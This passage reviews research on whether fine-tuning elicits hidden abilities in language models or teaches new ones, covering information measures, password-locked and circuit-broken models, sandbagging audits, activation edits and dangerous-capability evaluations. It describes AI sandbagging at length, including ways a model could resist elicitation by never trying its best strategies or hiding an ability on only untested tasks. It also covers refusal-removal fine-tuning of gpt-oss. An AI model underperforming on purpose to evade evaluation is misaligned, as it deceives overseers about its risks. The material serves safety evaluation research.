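Another way to limit the information is to let training change very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* did this in experiments that trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, but recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. As the number of parameters grew, recovery followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. The pattern held across model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and when the models had more computation for answering.

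The random selection matters because a deliberate one would add information. If researchers searched a model with 7 billion parameters for the best 100 to change, recording their choice would take about 2,700 bits, more than the 1,600 bits needed for the new values at 16 bits each. A random selection needs only the short number that starts the random-number generator, so the whole change would be a very short program in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' sense.

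A change of 1,600 bits can't contain a vocabulary or a large set of facts, so a model that improves on a broad test after such a change must already have had most of the knowledge it uses. But changes this small closed half of the gap only in the best cases, and that half may come from stopping in time and putting the answer in the right place. Closing the other half took roughly a hundred times as many parameters, which may have made the same abilities more reliable or added to them.

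### Slower training, more bits

EDL depends on how the developer trains the model. The four examples with losses of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits gave an EDL of 4 bits. If the developer repeats the training with a learning rate ten times smaller, the model learns more slowly, and its losses on the first pass might be 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits. The developer then makes extra passes until the test loss is again 0.5 bits. The EDL is now 10 − 2 = 8 bits, although the examples are the same and the final model is just as good.

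Donoway and colleagues regard this as useful, because some training procedures extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison. A fixed procedure works well for comparing two tasks on one model, but is harder to apply to two models that need different learning rates. Because the result depends on the procedure, no single number describes how much a base model lacked. They also limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can't yet use EDL to determine whether RLVR teaches models to reason, because RLVR has no fixed set of answers whose losses they could add up.

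EDL also measures prediction, and a model can predict better without solving more problems. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, for example, the small Qwen models got better at predicting reasoning traces with little or no gain in test scores. Their EDL would normally have been positive. They had learned something general about how such traces read, but it did not help them reach correct answers.

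### Only upper limits

Task complexity doesn't depend on one procedure, because it is the length of the shortest program of any kind. It also covers reinforcement learning, since an adapter has the same length however the developer produced it. But no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so researchers can only try some programs and report the shortest that worked, which gives an upper limit on the complexity. If they don't find a short program, the complexity may still be low.

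One of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results shows how loose the limit can be. For the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best GSM8K score they found was 58.4%, with a program of about 50 billion bits. The post-trained version scored 82.8%. Its weights, written out in full at 16 bits each, take about 48 billion bits and could themselves be used as the program, so a program of about that length can score 24 points higher than the best one they found.

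Adapters also take up more bits than the information they store. The researchers count 16 bits for every number in an ordinary adapter, but Tan and colleagues found that adapters store only a couple of bits per number. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried and failed to improve on their curve by combining a small set of examples with a few trained weights. They say they don't know whether the curve is close to the true minimum or their method was a poor one.

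Program length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a program of 5 million bits but could be large for one of 4,358 bits, most of which may be script. Differences of a thousand bits between short programs therefore mean little, but the difference between thousands and millions is much harder to attribute to the choice of language. Estimating the complexity of a task without any model is harder still, because it would require writing a short program for grade-school mathematics from scratch. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore never measure I(T_δ; θ), the information that the model contributes.

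### New things that take few bits

Even exact measurements would not settle whether training added something new. For example, the name of the lighthouse keeper at Quillmere can be encoded in about 20 bits, far fewer than the script that loads the model, but the base model can't have contained it.

A new rule, such as the meaning of the invented symbol ◊, is a harder case for EDL because it helps answer many questions. A model that can already multiply and add would predict only the first few examples poorly. EDL per example would therefore fall from the start, as it does when training gets a model to write out its steps, even though the rule is new. If the model instead had to learn the colours of a hundred lighthouses, EDL per example would rise and then fall, as it does with the hundred units.

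The shape of the curve is therefore better at showing whether training made one broad change or added many separate pieces than at showing whether the model already had the material before training. The two distinctions often coincide, because a language, a science or a body of facts has many parts, and a model that learns it from a few hundred bits must have had most of it beforehand. They differ when the model lacks only something small, such as one step in a procedure it otherwise knows.

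### Programs that make their own practice

A short program can also produce new abilities by running for a long time. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, learned to play chess and other board games at a superhuman level without training on any human games. It began with the rules and a randomly initialised network, played against itself, and adjusted the network to favour moves that led to wins. The rules and training code are short, and everything else came from computation.

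Task complexity measures how long a program is but not how long it runs. Superhuman chess therefore has low complexity even without a pretrained model, because the shortest program that plays it is at most as long as AlphaZero's code. By this measure, the trained network contains almost no information about chess, since having the network can't save more bits than that code contains. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general failing of classical information theory, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules and would have nothing to learn from practice.

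Epiplexity is a proposed measure of information for observers with limited computing power. Of the models that can run within a set amount of computation, one gives the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. Epiplexity is the amount of information in that model. A rough estimate is the area under the training loss curve above the final loss. For losses of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits and a final loss of 0.5, this gives 4 bits, the same as EDL.

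Long multiplication shows how the two kinds of measure differ. A few lines of code can print a million products of ten-digit numbers, so by program length the list contains very little information. To a network that can't multiply, most of the digits are almost random, at up to 3.3 bits each. If the network learns to multiply from the list, its loss falls, and it has absorbed a lot of information as measured by EDL or epiplexity. If the code prints the output of a good pseudorandom generator instead, the program is just as short and the digits are just as surprising, but the network never improves, so EDL and epiplexity both stay near zero. Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learned will help on any particular task.

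Language models can now train in a similar way. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model sets coding problems for itself and then solves them. Each problem gives two of a program, an input and an output, the model supplies the third, and a Python interpreter checks the result. The model gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so setting a problem that it solves on two tries out of eight earns 0.75. This pushes the model towards problems that are hard but still possible.

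Two 7-billion-parameter models practised only on code, with no outside problems or solutions, and their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The instructions for this training would make a fairly short program, because they contain no examples written by people or by a stronger model.

It is less clear than with AlphaZero whether the training taught these models anything. They had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and part of the gain may come from format, since Zhao and colleagues penalised badly formatted answers more than wrong ones. The small amount of information people supplied is no evidence either way, because self-play can build an ability with almost no information from people if it runs for long enough.

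A program's length in bits is much easier to interpret if we also know how much computation it uses. Two 4,000-bit programs count equally as task complexity, even if one is a prompt and the other is a script that runs weeks of self-play. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model's method must have come from the weights or from the examples in the prompt. The self-play script could have built the method during the run.

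## Fine-tuning as a test for deliberately hidden abilities

Researchers who fine-tune an ordinary model rarely know exactly what it could do beforehand, so they can't easily check whether a gain came from elicitation or teaching. They can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability it is known to have. If an elicitation method then fails to bring the ability out, they know the method is at fault.

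Such models also help researchers study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model isn't sandbagging, and fine-tuning is one of the main ways to find out.

### Abilities that seem to disappear

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only hides it. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, almost always a's, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions, every fine-tuning string had one more b than a, so the model could succeed by counting the a's and adding one. After this fine-tuning, it did badly when asked to count a's.

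The ability to count a's survived fine-tuning. A probe could often recover the number of a's from the model's activations, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the counting. Deleting neurons adds nothing to a network except the choice of which ones to delete, so the rest of the network must still have been able to count a's. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning had added.

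They also tried reverse fine-tuning, which trains the model on its original task again. In this difficult case, the model counted a's perfectly after about 3,000 steps. A control model that had originally learned to count b's needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

The researchers next used several methods to fine-tune models that write short children's stories to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control model's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table includes only the two fine-tuned models that wrote twists about as often as the control before this retraining, because the other four still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories.

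| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so the final score can't show which models had the ability beforehand. Only the speed of learning can, and the scores are weak evidence of it. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories, so the differences after 30 steps could easily be chance. The training loss is better evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

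### Locking an ability behind a password

In these experiments, fine-tuning hid an ability as a side effect of teaching the model to do something else. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities on purpose. They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The resulting password-locked model solves problems well with the password and makes a weak model's mistakes without it.

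For coding, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. The researchers first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, because the weak model otherwise often made no real attempt at the task.

They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Unlike Harding and Sharadin, they exclude prompts that themselves supply the capability, such as a French–English dictionary for a translation task. A password is clearly allowed, because it doesn't supply the capability.

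The password also makes it possible to measure how much of a hidden ability an elicitation method recovers. Suppose a locked model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, and fine-tuning without the password raises its score to 45%. Fine-tuning has then recovered 35 of the 40 hidden points, or about 88%.

### One good example

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using four. One worked solution is far too little to teach a model competition mathematics, so the fine-tuning mostly elicited an ability the model already had.

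Recovering a hidden ability on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter, and harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits, far less than a written answer. A model could also match the letters in a handful of demonstrations in many ways that don't involve giving its best answer.

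The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below the level it reached with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Scores rose slightly on two of the four main tasks even when the demonstrations came from the same weak model that the locked model had learned to imitate. Those demonstrations were no better than the answers the locked model was already giving, so fine-tuning can evidently recover a little of the hidden ability without any good examples.

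Unlocking one subject often unlocked others. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the rest, and there was also transfer between mathematics and coding. Transfer occurred even when each subject had its own password, though those locks worked less well even before fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little to restore performance in the locked ones.

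Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training with rewards alone, which recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in writing critiques of code. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that could solve hardly any of the problems, because the locked model then produced very few correct answers to reward.

### Stronger locks

Locks that are too easy to open can make an elicitation method look better than it is. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) built more robust locks with circuit-breaking, which trains both a model's answers and its internal activations to differ when the password is absent. It then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs.

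On multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring out the hidden ability of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones, but steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and report that combining methods helps.

The contrast is plausible because a multiple-choice answer requires only one correct letter, whereas a working program requires many correct tokens in a row. A prompt that briefly weakens the lock may be enough for the letter but not for the program.

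Fine-tuning looked less effective in a later test. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on both kinds of lock, using a base and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions. "Prefill" means that the researchers wrote the first few words of the model's answer, committing it to answer correctly.

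| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

Fine-tuning did far worse than prompting on the ordinary locked models, although the circuit-broken models were supposed to be harder. One likely reason is a lack of data. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations in their main experiments, and if they did the same here, the four answer letters supplied at most 8 bits of information. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations for this kind of question.

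A score reliably below the 25% expected from guessing, such as this 17.8%, suggests that the model can often tell which answer is right and is avoiding it. These models had learned to give wrong answers when they weren't given the password. Greenblatt and colleagues' models imitated a weaker model instead, and their low scores gave no such evidence.

### An audit with innocent models

All these experiments tested whether a method could recover an ability that the researchers knew was hidden. An auditor also has to decide whether any ability is hidden at all. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, turned this task into a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and a blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

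Both locked models, Cedar and Oak, came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and imitated an 8-billion-parameter one. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, but Oak only on computer-security challenges. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had no hidden abilities, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious. Baobab, for example, overused double negatives.

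The blue team first relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It classified only one of the five models correctly, calling all three innocent models sandbaggers and clearing Cedar, which was a sandbagger. In the next phase it could also fine-tune. For each test, it trained a model many times over on one correct solution from a stronger model. This exposed Cedar, but the team still classified only two models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on a security challenge.

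When the researchers did this after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. A single demonstration from the relevant test was therefore enough to restore both sandbaggers' full hidden performance. Demonstrations from other tests also worked well on Cedar but did not improve Oak's performance on the security challenges, so the transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found is not guaranteed.

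### Gains in models that hid nothing

The same training also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. An unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama, which the blue team knew was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Cedar's password raised its GPQA Diamond score by only 8 points. If the blue team had treated any gain of 8 points or more as proof of sandbagging, it would have wrongly accused Baobab.

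A model that isn't deliberately hiding abilities can also improve with fine-tuning, in several ways. Ordinary under-elicitation may have lowered scores on the reasoning tasks, since training the unmodified Llama on a coding solution raised its scores there as much as training it on one of the reasoning problems. A coding solution is unlikely to teach the content of those problems, but it could encourage the model to work more carefully or finish its answers properly. Baobab's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42% to 55% even during the training that gave it its odd habits.

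A single demonstration could teach a model to succeed at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always made the same replies and the model could copy the demonstrated moves. Most models reached nearly 100% after training on the demonstration, but this may show only that they had memorised one game. Cedar also reached 100% after training on a science question, which contained no moves to copy, so that score is good evidence that it could already play.

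The blue team's procedure could also make a model appear to improve when it hadn't, because it picked the point in training where the model scored best on the test. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 50% and the team tests it at ten points in training, on 200 questions each time. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 55% on average.

Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain from extra training can be a poor measure of how much it was hiding. Oak solved 28% of the security challenges by default and 41% with its password, so the lock accounted for 13 points. The original Llama model had scored 56%, so preparing Oak had damaged its performance even with the password. After the extra training, Oak solved about 63%, a gain of 35 points. About 15 of those points may have come from repairing the damage, and the last 7 took Oak beyond the original model.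 Those 7 points are only five or six challenges out of 78, so they could be new learning, better elicitation or luck.

How strongly a gain indicates sandbagging also depends on how common sandbagging is. Suppose 5 of 100 models are sandbagging, and all 5 gain at least 10 points from training, but so do 19 of the other 95. Only 5 of the 24 models with large gains, about 21%, are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, because removing it doesn't require anyone to explain why the score went up.

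### Opening a lock without training

When a model shows an ability after its weights are changed, there is always some doubt about whether the change added that ability. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) avoided this problem by editing the model's activations while it answered, instead of changing its weights.

At a given layer, the activation is a list of numbers, h. The researchers recorded it while the model answered with the password and again while it answered without, and took the direction of the average difference between the two, v. The edit replaces h with

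h − (h · v)v + tv,

where v has length 1 and t is the average value of h · v when the password is present. If v happened to point along the first number in the list, the edit would overwrite that number with t and leave all the others as they were. The researchers did this at five layers, which they chose without using the correct answers.

Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Figures above 100% mean a model did slightly better than it had with its password. Editing along a random direction recovered almost nothing.

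The lock behaved like a switch. In one model, h · v was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. As the researchers raised the value, accuracy stayed low until about 30 and then rose steeply, so setting the value to zero wasn't enough to unlock this model. Le and colleagues think this is why earlier attempts at steering failed. Their method recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two of Hofstätter and colleagues' locked models, but only 44% on a third.

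This is unusually clear evidence of elicitation. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers. An edit based on school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of biology, which those questions could not have taught. The weights never changed, so the model that succeeded is the same one that had failed. Fine-tuning may reach similar scores through the same mechanism, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

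Niyigaba and colleagues provide simpler evidence of the same kind. They told a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to underperform, and it scored about 24% on a general-knowledge test. It scored 53% when they switched off a small set of attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, but about 22% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. Removing part of a network's computation can't give it knowledge it lacked, so the model already had the knowledge behind the higher score.

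The method is limited in practice because Le and colleagues needed honest answers from the model to find v and t. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough, but they got the honest ones with the password. Without it, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge. The edit also failed on circuit-broken models. On one, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters, but the model's written answers were often incoherent, and counting only coherent ones reduced the figure to 35%.

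### How realistic the locks are

A password lock is probably easier to open than many natural obstacles, because its rule is simple and researchers have usually recently trained the model to do the hidden task well. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether adding the lock after pretraining made it unusually shallow. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of invented functions to four digits, with the lock either present from the start or added later. Locks present from the start took two to four times as much data to open as those added later, but the total was still small.

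Strategic underperformance could differ more, because a model that sandbags for its own reasons might have to work out when and how to do it, whereas Cedar and Oak follow a habit that the red team trained into them. Taylor and colleagues point out that this could make sandbagging easier to catch if the reasoning is visible, or harder if the model adapts to attempts at elicitation. In particular, training with rewards may fail to bring out an ability if the model does not cooperate. Le and colleagues found a similar switch in models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning, without any password, but the researchers had still rewarded those models for wrong answers. It is unknown whether the method would work on sandbagging that nobody had trained for.

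Natural latent abilities also differ in that they may have no trigger that unlocks them. A password-locked model can give its best answer to an ordinary question once the prompt includes the password. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had also stored the facts in the invented biographies, but when each person had only one biography, fine-tuning brought out very few of those facts because the model had not tied them to the names.

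## What safety evaluators can infer from fine-tuning

An evaluator who tests a new model before release can't check the results by unlocking the model with a password. A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates how much a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or how much harm it could do by itself. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and what safeguards it needs. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain such weapons (quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Ignorance*). To rule that out, an evaluator has to show that the model can't give such help, and a low score alone doesn't show that.

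A model may score low because it refused to answer, because the evaluator used a poor prompt or too few tools, because it was sandbagging, or because it lacks the ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports a clear case of refusal. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer them. After further training, which included removing its refusals, it scored above the experts' level of about 20%.

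### What people could get, and what the model might do

Joshua Clymer, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how high a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors, or hidden security holes, that the model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator gives the model a similar task, tries to get the best possible performance out of it, and extrapolates to the real deployment. Clymer separates two purposes that elicitation can serve:

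- **Human-bounding elicitation** estimates the most that people could get from a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. A red team stands in for the attackers, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are.
- **Generalization-bounding elicitation** estimates the most that the model might do by itself if something in deployment sets off behaviour that it didn't show in testing. The evaluator gets a version of the model to perform as well as it can, and assumes that the deployed model might do the same.

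Whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it matters much less for the first purpose, because if an attacker can fine-tune a model until it is dangerous, the harm is the same either way. The risk depends on how much money and effort the fine-tuning takes, and on whether the attacker could have managed without the model. An ability that appears after fine-tuning on ten easily written examples is a bigger concern than one that needs 10,000 examples from specialists, even if the ten examples taught the model something new. If the model stays on the developer's servers and users can't fine-tune it, an ability that appears only after fine-tuning matters less, unless someone steals the weights.

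An evaluator testing whether a model is hiding an ability needs to know whether the weights the developer will deploy have that ability. If fine-tuning taught the model the ability, the deployed version may not have it, and the evaluator would be wrong to treat the higher score after fine-tuning as evidence of sandbagging. Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability the model does have, which gives the evaluator false reassurance.

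Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Clymer gives the example of testing whether a model can evade safety tests by misbehaving only when it sees the year 2024. Training could probably teach this even to GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, so success after training is little evidence that a model could do it before. The evaluator can train on different tasks instead, but the model might then sandbag only on the tasks used for testing. Suppose an evaluator randomly picks five of ten dangerous tasks for training and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on the task that involves colluding with other models, there is a 50% chance that the training leaves that task out. Oak, the model that hid only its computer-security skills, shows that this problem is realistic, because demonstrations from other tests did not unlock those skills.

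Training on human demonstrations may elicit too little if the model's best strategy is unlike anything a person would do. A model might also recognise that it didn't write the demonstrations, imitate them during training and go on sandbagging when it writes its own answers. Training with rewards avoids both problems, but a model could keep its best strategies from being rewarded by never trying them. Clymer suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model carries them out.

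### What rules and company policies require

The most detailed legal guidance is in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only providers of the most advanced models, who must meet the Act's obligations but can do so in other ways. The Commission can enforce those obligations from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

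Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to use elicitation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception, including sandbagging. The chapter lists fine-tuning as one of these methods, along with better prompts, better tools and more computation per answer. The companies' evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and must test it with the kinds of tools it will have in ordinary use. They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that doesn't refuse, and enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the scores. For most of the risks it covers, the Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for this testing.

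The Code therefore covers both of Clymer's purposes, but it doesn't separate elicitation from teaching. Its glossary defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range it could probably attain. This definition suits evaluations of misuse risk, because attackers can enhance a model too. It suits tests for sandbagging less well, because an enhanced model may be able to do things that the original could not.

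Anthropic's policy has become less specific about elicitation. An early version called for using 1% of compute for it. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, follows a complete rewrite and sets no standard for elicitation. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with its evaluations, their results and its reasons for considering the risks justified. Without a fixed standard, Anthropic can adopt better methods quickly, but outsiders can't know in advance how hard it will try to elicit an ability.

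Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with what the Code requires. The reported methods include flexible token limits in computer-security tests and counting the best of five attempts at some weapons-related questions. Neither method changes the weights, so both are useful first steps for an evaluator who suspects sandbagging. However, a model that sandbags consistently could fail all five attempts.

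Evaluators also have to repeat their tests as models change. In a 2025 model card quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro over the following few months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm.

### OpenAI's attempt to make an open model dangerous

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and the developer can't take the model back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before releasing gpt-oss, the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach the level of risk that OpenAI calls "High", and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model at the High level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get without it.

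To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a computing budget of at least a million dollars and the ability to collect specialised data, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, mainly using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on computer security, with 264 practice challenges.

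The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and got better at using the browser. Removing refusals is elicitation, and the browser lets the model look up facts, so most of the gain required no new biological knowledge in the weights. On outside tests, the final model did about as well as OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged below the High level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest.

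In computer security, fine-tuning made no clear difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. It failed mainly through general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. On the professional-level challenges, which the researchers had kept out of training, the improvement was within the margin of error. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

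Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Repeating the whole attempt looked more promising, but they estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once would take 367 tries per challenge. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code could make that many tries on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention. The number of tries an evaluator should allow therefore depends on the kind of attack.

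OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had made a serious attempt to find an upper bound, using better training methods than most attackers had in 2025. But their training data was limited, their tools were fairly simple, and they did not pretrain the model further on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss. Those models might have done better if they had been fine-tuned too, so the comparison may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

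The bound also becomes less reliable over time, because the weights stay the same while attackers' methods improve. Clymer points out that developers can repeat their evaluations and respond to new methods as long as a model stays secure on their own servers. With an open model they can still repeat the evaluation, but they can't withdraw the copies that people already have.

### Models that never saw the material

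O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge during pretraining. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about biology with possible harmful uses. The strictest filter used a list of technical terms and removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

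To measure what the filter had removed, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. The paper's earlier version, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), reports that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

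One study compared filtering dangerous material out of the training data with circuit-breaking, which trains an unfiltered model to scramble its internal activations when it processes that material. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on unrelated Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models soon began answering questions about the dangerous material again, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The Wikipedia text could not have taught the missing facts, so the circuit-broken models must still have had them. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning elicited existing knowledge, and the filtered models serve as a control because they had little of that knowledge to elicit.

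The next test trained the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* reports that the filtered models could improve, but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Much of this gain probably came from teaching the models new knowledge. The training took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used under 0.1% as many tokens as pretraining, so computation was a small obstacle. Collecting the text could be a larger obstacle, though the researchers had a ready-made set of over 24,000 documents.

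A less thorough filter may have a much smaller effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such reduction. The remaining half may still contain several accounts of most facts.

Even thoroughly filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit-breaking made it harder for models to use such passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with them. An evaluator who tests a filtered model without a search tool will therefore underestimate what a user could get from it. However, a user with a search tool could often find the same passage directly, so the model may contribute less than its score suggests.

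### Controls that make the result informative

The Code's examples of good practice include keeping test questions out of the training data, using large enough samples and repeating evaluations under different conditions. Evaluators need further comparisons to work out whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it. In the invented example below, an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 four-option questions about a restricted subject, none of which appear in the training data.

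| Model | Fine-tuning data | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | Correct answers on all topics | 30% | 64% |
| Model under test | The same questions with shuffled answers | 30% | 42% |
| Model under test | Correct answers on half the topics, tested on the rest | 30% | 60% |
| Comparison model without the subject in its pretraining | Correct answers on all topics | 26% | 38% |

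**A comparison model known to lack the ability** shows how much the examples can teach. Here it gained 12 points, either from facts in the examples or by learning to exploit clues in how the questions were written. The model under test gained 34 points. Something it had learned earlier probably accounts for much of the 22-point difference, but as in the Swahili example, that earlier learning may only have helped it learn faster from the examples. O'Brien and colleagues' models are well suited to this comparison because they have the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens, some with the documents that the filter removed and some without. Developers of the largest models rarely have such a pair, since they would have to pay for pretraining twice. A smaller model is a poorer substitute because it may gain less just from being worse at learning.

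Shuffled answers can't teach the model which answers are right, so the 12-point gain from training on them must come from something else, such as the model refusing less or starting to choose one of the options. If the score had not risen, the gain from correct answers could still have come from something other than teaching, because training on wrong answers can also discourage a model from using what it knows.

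An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows why this control is useful. They trained filtered models on biology documents that another model had rewritten to contain false information, and the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. With accurate documents, they could easily have mistaken this part of the gain for new knowledge.

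**Held-out topics** test whether the gain depends on facts in the training examples. The model in the table reached 60% on topics it hadn't trained on, so most of its improvement probably didn't come from those facts. But a model that sandbags on only one topic may keep doing so if the evaluator holds that topic out. To address this, the evaluator can repeat the experiment so that each topic is in the training data in some runs and held out in others. If the model improves on a topic only when it trains on that topic, it may have been hiding the knowledge or lacking it, and the comparison model can help show which is more likely.

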